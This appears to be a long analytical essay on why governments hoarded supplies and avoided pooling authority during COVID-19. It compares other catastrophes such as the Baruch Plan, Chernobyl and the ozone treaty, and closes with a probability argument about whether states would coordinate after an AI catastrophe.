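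Rivalry can lead governments to give more while making them less willing to pool. A government that delivers vaccine itself receives gratitude and perhaps a vote at the UN. If a shared body distributes the same doses, the donor gets less credit and cannot decide who benefits. This helps explain why so many donated doses went through national channels, though not why governments kept scarce doses for their own people.

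### Voters and distrust of experts

A government that keeps vaccines at home can expect its voters to notice, and the people abroad who would have received them cannot vote it out. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* argues more generally that states may hoard medical supplies when the political reward at home outweighs the benefit to the world. Welsh adds that the emergency made people more conscious of their citizenship, because they relied on their own government to protect them and, if they were abroad, to bring them home. A catastrophe could therefore strengthen the national loyalties that pooling requires people to set aside.

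Elections cannot be the whole explanation, because governments without competitive elections behaved similarly. Russia banned mask exports in early March 2020, at about the same time as Germany. Rulers without free elections still fear unrest, and any government may feel a duty to its own citizens. The evidence better fits the broad claim that governments put their own populations first than a narrow claim about democracy.

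The reviews also blame hostility to science. According to the Panel, leaders who dismissed the evidence undermined public trust and compliance, and the countries with the worst results had devalued science. The Lancet commission criticised members of the public who defied basic precautions, often under the influence of misinformation. These failures probably caused many deaths, but they did not necessarily prevent countries from cooperating.

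Distrust of scientists is a poor explanation for the lack of pooling, because trust was high in 2020, when governments were seizing masks and reserving vaccines. Wellcome, a British health foundation, found that trust in scientists had risen worldwide between 2018 and 2020. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found that 87 percent of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, but only 73 percent in October 2023. Countries that followed scientific advice closely also bought vaccines for themselves. The Panel praised New Zealand's containment of the virus but also listed it among the countries that had secured enough vaccine to cover their populations twice over. Distrust became more relevant during the treaty talks, when campaigners claimed that WHO would be able to order lockdowns.

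The change of American president in January 2021 allows a rough test of the Panel's emphasis on leadership. Under Biden the United States stayed in WHO, promised money to COVAX and supported the IMF's new reserves, all of which Trump had opposed. But it still gave priority to American vaccine orders in the first months of 2021 and did not offer WHO the right to inspect its laboratories. The new leadership affected the government's willingness to contribute much more than its willingness to give up authority.

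### Did the opportunity pass too soon?

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why a crisis sometimes changes policy and often does not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with American officials working on health and transport, he distinguished three things that usually develop separately:

- a problem that officials and the public take seriously;
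- a proposal that specialists have already worked out;
- political conditions that favour action, such as a new government or a change in public mood.

When all three come together, a "policy window" opens, and an advocate with a proposal ready can attach it to the problem and get it adopted. The window closes when attention shifts, when officials feel they have done enough, or when supporters of change leave office.

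The Panel reasoned similarly. It described a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which governments promise reform during an outbreak and lose interest once it fades. To break the cycle, it wanted states to adopt a pandemic convention within six months, while political will was at its peak. The Panel reported on 12 May 2021, but states did not agree to start negotiating until 1 December, after the proposed deadline for adopting the convention had passed. The negotiating body first met on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. By that September, *The Lancet*'s editors wrote that the war, climate change and economic instability had drawn attention away from COVID-19.

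Later reviews record the loss of momentum. The Independent Panel's *Transforming or tinkering* (2022) repeats the Panel's finding from November 2021 that change had been "too slow, and too little". In *No Time to Gamble*, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf (2024) describe a "dangerous lack of progress" on the recommendations they had made as the Panel's co-chairs. Several treaty commitments also weakened between the draft of February 2023 and the text that governments adopted two years later.

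But attention had not faded when governments made many of their most important decisions. They hoarded masks in March 2020, when the pandemic dominated public life in much of the world. More than 10,000 people a day were dying when the Panel asked high-income countries to provide poorer ones with more than two billion doses by mid-2022. A month later, the G7 pledged 870 million over a year. The G20 also held a global health summit in May 2021. According to Welsh, it produced sixteen principles with no specific targets or deadlines, and stressed that states' commitments were voluntary.

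A follower of Kingdon could reply that attention supplies only one of the three conditions. Specialists had proposals, including several from reviews of earlier epidemics, but most governments did not want to give up authority. This is a reasonable reading of 2021, when World Politics Review criticised the Panel for offering neither a strategy for achieving its reforms nor a means of making states comply. However, Kingdon's account then describes the failure more than it explains it, because it leaves open why the political conditions were missing. Kingdon also based the account on a single country, where one legislature can turn a proposal into law. A treaty needs similar conditions in dozens of capitals at once, and they are unlikely to last through years of negotiation.

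The Panel and Welsh disagree about what governments should have done with the time they had. Welsh thinks that binding agreements often contain only what the least willing party will accept, and that non-binding arrangements were more likely to improve the response to pandemics. The Pandemic Agreement supports her first claim, since it is binding in form but requires little of states on exports or dose sharing. Her second claim has less support. The G20's principles and the promises of restraint that trade ministers made in 2022 were voluntary, and neither shifted any decision away from national governments.

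### Which explanations also fit Europe?

An explanation should cover the successes as well as the failures. EU members blocked mask exports to one another in March 2020 but had pooled vaccine purchases and debt by July. The table compares what each explanation would have predicted. It also includes the separate vaccine contracts of Britain, the EU and the United States, because they are allies.

| Explanation | EU mask bans, March 2020 | Allies' separate vaccine contracts | EU joint vaccines and debt, June–July 2020 |
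|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing scarce goods is costly and brings little back | Fits | Fits | Fits, because the costs came later and the economies were linked |
| National action was good enough | Fits | Fits | Fits only for members that could not cope alone |
| Harm was uneven | Fits | Fits poorly | Does not fit |
| Rivalry came first | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Leaders put voters first | Fits | Fits | Fits, because voters saw few immediate losses |
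| Attention faded | Does not fit | Does not fit | Explains the EU's speed compared with WHO, but not its change of policy |

Uneven harm explains the European case least well. Output fell by about 11 percent in Spain in 2020 and by about 4 percent in Germany, yet Germany agreed to share the cost of recovery through a common fund. The fund's supporters used this difference as an argument for it. Rivalry between states is consistent with the fund, but not with the bans that the same countries placed on exporting masks to one another.

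The structure of the choice fits all three columns. Sharing masks took them from hospitals at once, whereas the joint contracts took no existing doses and repayment of the recovery grants would not start until 2028. In the payoff table's terms, Germany also got back more of the benefit than states do in most international schemes, because helping Italy and Spain avoid a collapse protected German exporters and perhaps the euro itself.

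An explanation based on voters makes almost the same predictions. Voters notice an empty hospital storeroom sooner than a repayment eight years away, so a leader concerned only with re-election would have made the same choices as Germany's leader. Angela Merkel had already said that she would not run again, which may have made the decision easier, but her party still faced an election the following year. Because the scarce goods were also the ones voters noticed, the European record cannot show whether scarcity or voters mattered more.

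It is equally hard to say whether the EU gained most from its smaller membership, its common market, its lack of serious internal rivals or its legal procedure for acting quickly. The financial pool also required no government to admit inspectors or accept blame for the outbreak. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, and one pandemic is not enough to measure their effects separately. The United States and China were rivals that could each act alone, so we also cannot tell from their behaviour in 2020 what two rivals would do if neither could protect itself.

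## Did other catastrophes lead to more pooling, and was severity the reason?

The 1918 influenza pandemic probably killed more people than COVID-19 did, in a world with less than a quarter of the population, but governments signed no agreement about influenza afterwards. The Chernobyl nuclear accident killed about 30 people in its first months, but governments adopted two treaties within five months. The table compares these cases with six others. Times are counted from the event unless the entry gives another starting point. Levels are on the scale from 1 (sharing information) to 6 (obeying a body that can overrule a government).

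| Event | Deaths | Main result and time taken | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17 to 100 million | No agreement on influenza; a League of Nations health body in the early 1920s | 1 |
| Second World War | 70 to 85 million | UN Charter, seven weeks after Germany's surrender | 6 for most states, but not for the five with a veto |
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | 110,000 to 210,000 by the end of the year | Baruch Plan, proposed after 10 months and never adopted | 6 proposed, none reached |
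| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months; thousands more projected from cancer | Two conventions, 5 months | 1 and 2 |
| Ozone hole, reported 1985 | None counted | Montreal Protocol, 28 months after the report | 4, plus a common fund (3) from 1990 |
| SARS, 2003 | 774 | New health regulations, 26 months after WHO's global alert | 4 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | No direct count | Financial Stability Board, 7 months after Lehman Brothers failed; Basel III, 27 months | 2 |
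| COVID-19 | 22.1 million excess deaths, 2020–23 | Amended health regulations, 4 years 4 months after WHO declared the emergency; Pandemic Agreement, about a year later | 4 in form, mostly 2 in substance |

Severity predicts these results badly. The war was the deadliest case, but it fits the hypothesis only in part. The two pandemics that killed millions led to no more pooling than the ozone hole, to which no individual death had been traced.

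Other health emergencies are a closer comparison, because WHO was in charge each time. States rewrote the health regulations after SARS but left them unchanged after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, which killed more than 11,000 people. Timing explains part of the difference. WHO's members had asked for a revision in 1995, so SARS sped up work that was already eight years old, while the rules were still fairly new after Ebola.

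### An influenza and a war

The 1918 influenza pandemic is arguably a poor test of the hypothesis. It arrived in the last year of the First World War, when several governments were censoring bad news. Many doctors blamed a bacterium, and nobody isolated a human influenza virus until 1933, so governments could hardly have agreed on how to control the disease. An international health office had existed in Paris since 1907, but it mainly collected reports on diseases such as cholera. Typhus in eastern Europe did more than influenza to prompt the League of Nations' health work. When states revised their sanitary convention in 1926, they added duties to report epidemics of typhus and smallpox, but not influenza.

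The Second World War is better evidence that catastrophe can lead to pooling. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every member to impose sanctions, and it can authorise war. Few states would have accepted this in 1938. But the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China were pooling control over other states, since each received a veto and the Council could not give any of them an order against its will. Great-power diplomats had also begun drafting the Charter in Washington in August 1944, so a draft existed before the war ended.

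Western Europe went further in 1951, when France, West Germany, Italy and three smaller neighbours put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority that could fine companies and, in a crisis, limit their production. France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years, and these industries had armed both. Of the cases here, this comes closest to rivals handing over control of a dangerous capability because of a catastrophe.

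The war, however, destroyed the German government rather than simply persuading it to cooperate. West Germany was under occupation when the French proposed the scheme, and joining it helped free the country from Allied limits on its heavy industry. A pandemic, by contrast, usually leaves in power the governments that would have to give up authority.

### What the Baruch Plan would have pooled

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission with 12 members, including the Soviet Union and the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. That March a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer finished the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the Commission, altered its proposals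 and presented them on 14 June.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, proposes an International Atomic Development Authority with powers that no world body has had before or since. It would:

- manage every plant that produced fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and own what the plant made;
- survey the world's uranium and thorium and bring both under its control;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
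- license and inspect all other atomic work, such as research reactors;
- send its staff freely into any country.

The Authority would have run the dangerous plants itself, not just inspected them. Oppenheimer's group had concluded that inspectors alone would not be enough. A national reactor can make fuel for electricity or material for bombs, so an inspector has to work out what its owner intends. If only the Authority may operate such plants, finding one run by anyone else is enough to prove a violation.

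The Authority would have spread its plants around the world, so that no country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. But Baruch warned that a government which seized a plant on its territory might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

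Governments in the 1940s discussed international control of atomic weapons but nothing comparable for any other weapon, and the proposals would have placed heavier obligations on states than even the UN Charter did. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, give several reasons why people took the idea seriously. The public and many officials expected atomic bombs to destroy whole cities in the next major war, and they had just lived through a war that made ordinary diplomacy look like a failure. American influence was growing, and new institutions were appearing anyway. The scientists who had built the bomb also had great prestige and campaigned for international control.

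So catastrophe did widen what a powerful government was willing to propose, but it is less clear how much the United States was willing to give up. Under its proposal, the survey of uranium would have come near the beginning, but the United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of those it had only once the whole system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could have walked away after learning where Soviet uranium was and before surrendering anything important.

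### Why American and Soviet terms could not be reconciled

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons. The two proposals differed on almost every important point.

| | American terms | Soviet terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Survey uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | Ban atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | Keep them until the control system works | Destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
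| Dangerous plants | The Authority manages them | Governments keep them |
| Checking | The Authority's staff have free access | Committees under the Security Council; from late 1946, inspection bodies as well |
| Punishment | Swift, with no veto | National law, with any international action left to the Security Council and its veto |

The order of the steps mattered because either side might have backed out partway. If the American plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have kept its bombs and gained a map of Soviet uranium. If the Soviet plan had collapsed after three months, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs while Soviet scientists kept working on one in secret. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and had to show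 both at the start.

In 1948 the Soviet Union offered to let a ban on atomic weapons and a system of control take effect at the same time. This might have settled the dispute over which should come first, but inspection would still have been a security risk, because an inspector who can find a hidden bomb factory can also tell his own air force where it is. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given the United States enough information to feel safe without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

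The veto received more attention than either problem, though it probably deserved less. Gromyko insisted that it "should be retained in any circumstances", according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. The Soviet delegation also argued that removing it would violate the UN Charter, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute missed the point. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, and no voting rule could force them to fight or prevent them from fighting.

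Soviet diplomats softened their position on inspection. In July Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. By November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was asking Stalin to approve permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reproduces the cables but cautions that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to the talks does not mean they wanted an agreement. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject all inspection.

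At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

By then neither government expected to succeed. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The American administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many American officials also saw the bomb as their best means of defending western Europe after their army had shrunk. They expected their monopoly to last many years, but it ended with the Soviet test in August 1949. The opportunity for agreement had probably gone three years before that test, if it ever existed, although *you need to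 know about the baruch plan*, a forum post from 2026, treats the test as the end of it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the outcome. The case still counts heavily against the hypothesis. The danger was obvious, nobody disputed who had dropped the bombs, and experts had written a detailed plan. The two governments whose consent mattered most had recently been allies, but each valued having a bomb more than the protection a shared body could promise.

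They later accepted a more modest arrangement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes nuclear power and checks that governments do not divert material to weapons, but it owns no mines or bomb plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made IAEA inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons and let five countries keep their weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw on this history. According to one of them, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. As with the UN Charter, the leading rivals agreed to bind other states and largely exempted themselves.

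### Few deaths and quick agreements

The quickest agreement in the table came after Chernobyl, and it required little of governments. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. By 26 September states had adopted one convention on notifying other countries of an accident and another on helping after one. Neither convention lets anyone inspect or close a reactor, and the second does not oblige governments to send help.

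Preparation explains much of the speed. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, its lawyers and engineers could draft quickly, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The Soviet government was also embarrassed and had begun to promise more openness. When a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, the IAEA was larger and more experienced, and the accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments adopted an action plan with no legal force.

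The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went much further, although most of the damage had not yet happened. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. By then the UN's environment agency had brought governments together to sign a framework convention. DuPont, the largest producer of the gases, soon began to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes.

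Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the timetable for gases it already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the result binds those who voted against it. In practice they have decided by consensus, but the rule still gives them pooled control of a narrow activity, and both the United States and China accept it. A fund helps poorer countries pay for substitutes, and members may not trade the listed chemicals with outsiders, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

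After the 2008 financial crisis, governments acted quickly and kept their authority. The new Financial Stability Board monitors banks and issues standards that its members have no legal duty to follow. It also publishes a list of the banks whose failure would threaten the whole system. Wilkinson and colleagues note that banks that score high enough to be listed face closer supervision and must hold more capital. National regulators impose those requirements. Poorer countries, which had not caused the crisis, had little say in the rules. Stronger pooling came only in the euro area, where governments gave the European Central Bank direct supervision of the largest banks in 2014.

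### Two lists of conditions

A newsletter essay on warning shots and the Chatham House paper by Wilkinson and colleagues try to explain why some crises lead to agreements and others do not. The essay compares Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in the United States, which released little radiation. Wilkinson and colleagues base their conditions for agreement on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, which they compare with COVID-19 and with WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 2017.

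| Newsletter essay | Wilkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| An established institution with expertise and the standing to bring states together | Institutional capacity that already exists |
| Clear evidence of what caused the harm | Clarity about causes |
| Harm that crosses borders | Harm that strikes the major powers alike |
| Political interests that point the same way | Authority concentrated in a few hands |
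| Solutions ready to use | |

The lists differ most on how to classify WHO. In the essay, WHO is an existing institution that could not overcome hostile politics, so institutions help but are not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues treat it as too weak to count as one. They write that it lacked means of enforcement and that governments had already weakened it, which left "no institutional foundations to empower".

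The essay's reading is more consistent. Both publications credit the IAEA with the success after Chernobyl, but it could not enforce reactor safety in 1986 either, so a test that requires enforcement powers would rule it out too. The two bodies did face different tasks. The IAEA had to help states write down a duty to warn each other, which a body of experts can do, whereas WHO would have had to take masks and vaccines from governments that wanted them. Whether an institution is strong enough depends on what the crisis requires of it, which neither list takes into account.

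Both lists are also selective. The essay uses well-documented events that people in AI governance often mention, and Wilkinson and colleagues chose three events that differed in impact and type of response. Neither list includes forgotten crises that led to nothing.

The essay also has only four main cases, while its five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. Many other lists of conditions would fit those cases. For example, the two clear successes date from 1986 and 1987, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. A list containing only "improving relations between the superpowers" would explain the four cases just as well. The essay appropriately describes its conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model.

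Some of the conditions are also much easier to recognise once the outcome is known. Governments that sign a treaty have, almost by definition, found that their interests align. In 1985 few observers would have expected President Reagan's administration, which generally opposed regulation, to press for a strong ozone treaty, as it later did. A fair test would have someone score the conditions before knowing the result.

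Cases outside the two samples give mixed support to the essay's list. The founders of the UN built a new institution rather than empowering the League of Nations, so a strong existing body is not always necessary. The Baruch Plan had a clear cause and a ready solution, but the US and Soviet governments wanted different things and the plan failed, which suggests that political interests matter more than the other items on the list.

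More fundamentally, neither list was designed to explain pooling. The essay is about when warning shots lead to international agreements, and Wilkinson and colleagues ask when crises lead to lasting governance. By their accounts, Chernobyl and the 2008 crisis met nearly all the conditions, yet the main global results were a duty to warn neighbours and a set of voluntary banking standards. Even if the lists are right, they cover only when governments will agree on something, which is much easier than pooling control.

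### Would a worse catastrophe help?

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, claims that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The creation of the UN supports this claim, but other cases do not. States agreed in 1959 to keep military bases out of Antarctica without a disaster there. Governments finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both the United States and China, in 1992, after more than a decade of talks and the end of the Cold War. Better relations probably contributed more to the agreement than any single chemical attack. Even if major change did require a crisis, it would not follow that a crisis is enough to produce it, or that a larger crisis is more effective than a small one.

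Severity could encourage pooling by discrediting the old arrangements, as it did in 1945. But a treaty can only prevent future harm, so past deaths are a poor measure of what it offers governments. The ozone hole had killed nobody, but it returned every spring, and scientists expected many more skin cancers if ozone-depleting gases kept accumulating. The atomic bombings killed far fewer people than the rest of the war, but they led to the boldest proposal for pooling control because people expected the next war to be worse. By the time the pandemic treaty was ready, most voters thought COVID-19 was over.

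Expecting harm doesn't guarantee that states will pool control either, as the Baruch Plan and climate change show. Wilkinson and colleagues note that governments promise less on climate than the problem requires because they disagree about who is responsible and who should pay. The losses will be enormous by most forecasts, but cutting emissions is costly now, and countries differ in how much they expect to suffer.

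Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that a limited crisis may sometimes be easier to manage. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals badly enough to get ministers' attention, but technical experts could handle it informally, without a summit. Britain then reorganised its response to cyberattacks. The example supports the claim only within one country, since the attack led to very little new international governance. It is also somewhat at odds with their other conclusion, that the best prospects come from economic and infrastructure crises that hit every major power.

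A much worse event could also destroy what governments need to cooperate. To negotiate and run a shared body, they need diplomats who can meet, working communications, experts whom both sides trust, and money that isn't needed more urgently at home. COVID-19 strained these only slightly, but the World Health Assembly of May 2020 still shrank to a two-day video meeting. Diplomats wrote the UN Charter in San Francisco, in a rich country whose cities the war had hardly touched and whose government could pay for much of the postwar order. If the war had ruined the United States as badly as Germany, the need for a Security Council would have been at least as great, but it is hard to see who would have built one.

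## Does the pandemic record predict how states would respond to an AI catastrophe?

In early 2021 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, was telling people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. By October 2022 he thought the practice had gone badly. Posting as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he drew a pessimistic lesson for AI. His test was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other microbe new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The argument has four steps:

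1. COVID-19 killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, so it was a warning shot about dangerous pathogens.
2. Restricting gain-of-function research after the pandemic should have been far easier than restricting AI. Governments pay for much of the research and few people have a stake in it, whereas companies expect large profits from AI and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
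3. Governments did almost nothing about the research.
4. Nobody should therefore expect a warning shot to make governments coordinate on AI.

A worldwide ban on such research would be a binding rule, the fourth level of the scale. If governments cannot manage that, they are even less likely to obey a shared body that controls AI. Soares accepts that someone could consistently believe AI will go well without governments' help. But anyone who thinks that help is necessary has to explain why sensible advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

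### What has changed on risky virus research

The third step was roughly right in 2022 but is now out of date for the United States. The American government had already paused funding for some of this work in 2014, after a dispute over bird flu experiments, and lifted the pause in 2017. According to one reply to Soares's post, a Senate bill to make the pause permanent stalled in 2021.

A new review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In the order, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order ended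 federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other "countries of concern", and in countries with weak oversight, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). It also suspended federally funded projects that might count as dangerous.

The replacement came in July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, including making a pathogen spread more easily, making a vaccine less effective and recreating an extinct pathogen (United States Government, 2026). An independent body will review borderline proposals, and researchers who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NIH, 2026),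 the director of NIH, the main American funder of medical research, describes this as the first explicit prohibition.

The policy has large gaps. It does not ban privately funded work, which would take a new law. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reported in mid-November that further legislation was still necessary. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed rules. Scientists may still design new pathogens on a computer, as long as they do not make them and no listed foreign institution or person takes part. By November the government had separately imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a news digest in Homeland Security Newswire.

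Scientists disagree about whether the policy is wise. Wain-Hobson largely welcomes it in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. ASM (2026), the American society of microbiologists, warns that its broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The Chinese site Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. These objections weaken Soares's second step, because he described the research as something that half a dozen scientists found interesting, and a broad restriction affects many more people.

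None of these measures is international. The United States Government only "encourages global cessation" of the research. HHS, the American health department, calls the policy an "America First" approach and invites other countries to adopt similar rules. The closest existing treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors and permits research for peaceful purposes. In September 2025 Trump proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. The United States also gave up some influence over laboratories in China when it ended its grants to them, because they no longer have to accept American conditions in return for funding.

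Events since 2022 contradict the claim that governments did almost nothing, but they give no reason to expect coordination. One government, the United States, restricted its own spending more than five years after the emergency began. A commenter called Roko had predicted in 2022 that technical proof of a laboratory origin would lead to significant action. Neither proof nor strong new evidence about the virus's origin appeared, but the White House was convinced of a laboratory origin anyway. A warning shot can therefore change policy years later because of what a particular government believes about it, whether or not other governments agree.

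### Was the pandemic a fair comparison?

In the discussion of Soares's post, Fabian Schimpf questioned the first step of the argument, saying that officials who thought the virus had come from animals had no reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine technology, which protects people wherever a virus comes from. Later events give Bensinger some support. The American government spent heavily on vaccines in 2020, but in August 2025 it cancelled nearly $500 million of projects using mRNA, the technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

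AI might have the same problem. Bensinger thought the step from an early AI accident to the danger of a superintelligent system was larger than the step from a possible laboratory leak to a certain one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, expected people to explain away an AI accident, for instance by blaming a wicked chief executive. If they are right, an AI warning shot would be harder to interpret than the pandemic, which would strengthen Soares's argument.

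Other commenters asked whether anyone had seriously tried to restrict gain-of-function research. Soares wrote of "valiant effort", but one commenter could not name a single project aimed at it in effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many people worried about AI belong. A researcher posting as LawrenceC said that far more of the movement's members worked on AI policy. Governments' inaction is weaker evidence if few people were asking them to act. Vaniver replied that if the movement had judged such an obvious policy not worth attempting, that was itself a bad sign for AI.

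Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made the more basic objection that COVID-19 is only one example, and that governments are so large and inconsistent that they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He still gave them only about a 10 percent chance of behaving sensibly about advanced AI. A commenter called Mau replied that governments had done fairly well at nuclear non-proliferation. Mau considered this a harder task because countries have much stronger reasons to want a bomb than to want gain-of-function research.

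LawrenceC agreed that non-proliferation was probably harder but noted that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Many of those countries depended on one of the two for protection, so the superpowers could pressure them. He added that AI is more useful than many weapons that governments have failed to ban, and that it makes money. Kaj Sotala recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg's study of past bans found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Non-proliferation therefore supports Kokotajlo's general point but gives little reason to expect rivals to pool control, since the superpowers kept their own weapons.

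LawrenceC also argued that the American government took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it saw AI as a matter of national security and because the subject was less partisan. Another commenter, quanticle, answered that such attention could make matters worse, since a government determined to beat China might accept the danger in order to win. Jacob Cannell gave the example of the atomic bomb, which Western governments hurried to build once physicists convinced them it was possible. Officials who treat a technology as a security matter may control it more tightly at home, but they also have more reason to keep it from an international body, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed.

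Several people in the discussion had never expected much from governments. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who both work on AI safety, hoped a warning shot would persuade AI companies to take more care. Thomas Larsen estimated the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 percent. If one came, he gave an 80 percent chance that people would put more effort into safety and advance AI more cautiously, and if they did, a 70 percent chance that this would be enough. These estimates put the chance of all three at less than 6 percent. Habryka offered to bet against the 80 percent estimate.

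Eli Lifland thought a warning shot much more likely, at 75 percent, but gave only a 5 percent chance that a well-executed plan would then prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen. After allowing for the chance that nobody would have a good plan or the influence to carry it out, his overall estimate was 0.66 percent. Both men said their numbers were quick guesses.

The pandemic gives limited support to the hope that AI companies would behave better after a warning shot, since the large vaccine makers did not share manufacturing knowledge they could sell. Even if AI companies did behave better, they would keep control, and each could change its mind later.

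### How much should one failure lower expectations?

Vaniver and Mau ended up agreeing that failure at a task that looks easy is some evidence of failure at a harder one, but Mau thought this evidence was much too weak to show that policy could not help with AI.

Suppose that before COVID-19 an observer gave a 40 percent chance that states can pool control after a catastrophe. Even if they can, they would sometimes fail, because some catastrophes offer poor conditions for it. Suppose the chance of failure after COVID-19 was 60 percent if states can pool control and 95 percent if they cannot, with the remaining 5 percent allowing for luck.

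In 1,000 imagined worlds, states are capable in 400 and incapable in 600. They fail after COVID-19 in 240 of the first group and 570 of the second, so failure occurs in 810 worlds altogether. States are capable in 240 of those 810, or about 30 percent:

(0.40 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.81 ≈ 0.30

The failure has lowered the observer's estimate from 40 to 30 percent. The size of the drop depends mostly on how often capable states would have failed anyway.

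| Chance that capable states would still have failed | Failures with capable states | Failures with incapable states | Chance that states are capable, given the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 360 | 570 | 39% |
| 60% | 240 | 570 | 30% |
| 20% | 80 | 570 | 12% |

The evidence supports something closer to the middle row than to the last row, which fits the view that the pandemic offered nearly ideal conditions for pooling. Rich countries could largely protect themselves, deaths peaked at different times, and voters wanted the scarce goods immediately, so even capable states had reasons to fail. But 90 percent seems too forgiving, because governments still avoided firm duties after the emergency had ended.

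An observer should also avoid counting the same failure twice. The hoarding of vaccines, the weak treaty and the absence of a global ban on risky research overlap as evidence because they involve many of the same governments, rivalries and years. Treating just two of them as independent, each with the 60 and 95 percent figures, would lower the estimate to 21 percent instead of 30 and exaggerate what a single pandemic can show. Earlier failures such as the Baruch Plan are more independent, though each had special circumstances.

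The 30 percent estimate is also not a forecast for AI. Suppose capable states would pool control after an AI catastrophe half the time, and incapable ones 5 percent of the time. The chance of pooling control of AI would then have been 23 percent before COVID-19. It would now be 18 percent if the middle row of the table is right and 11 percent if the last row is. The pandemic should make people more pessimistic, but it cannot by itself settle whether states would pool control of AI.

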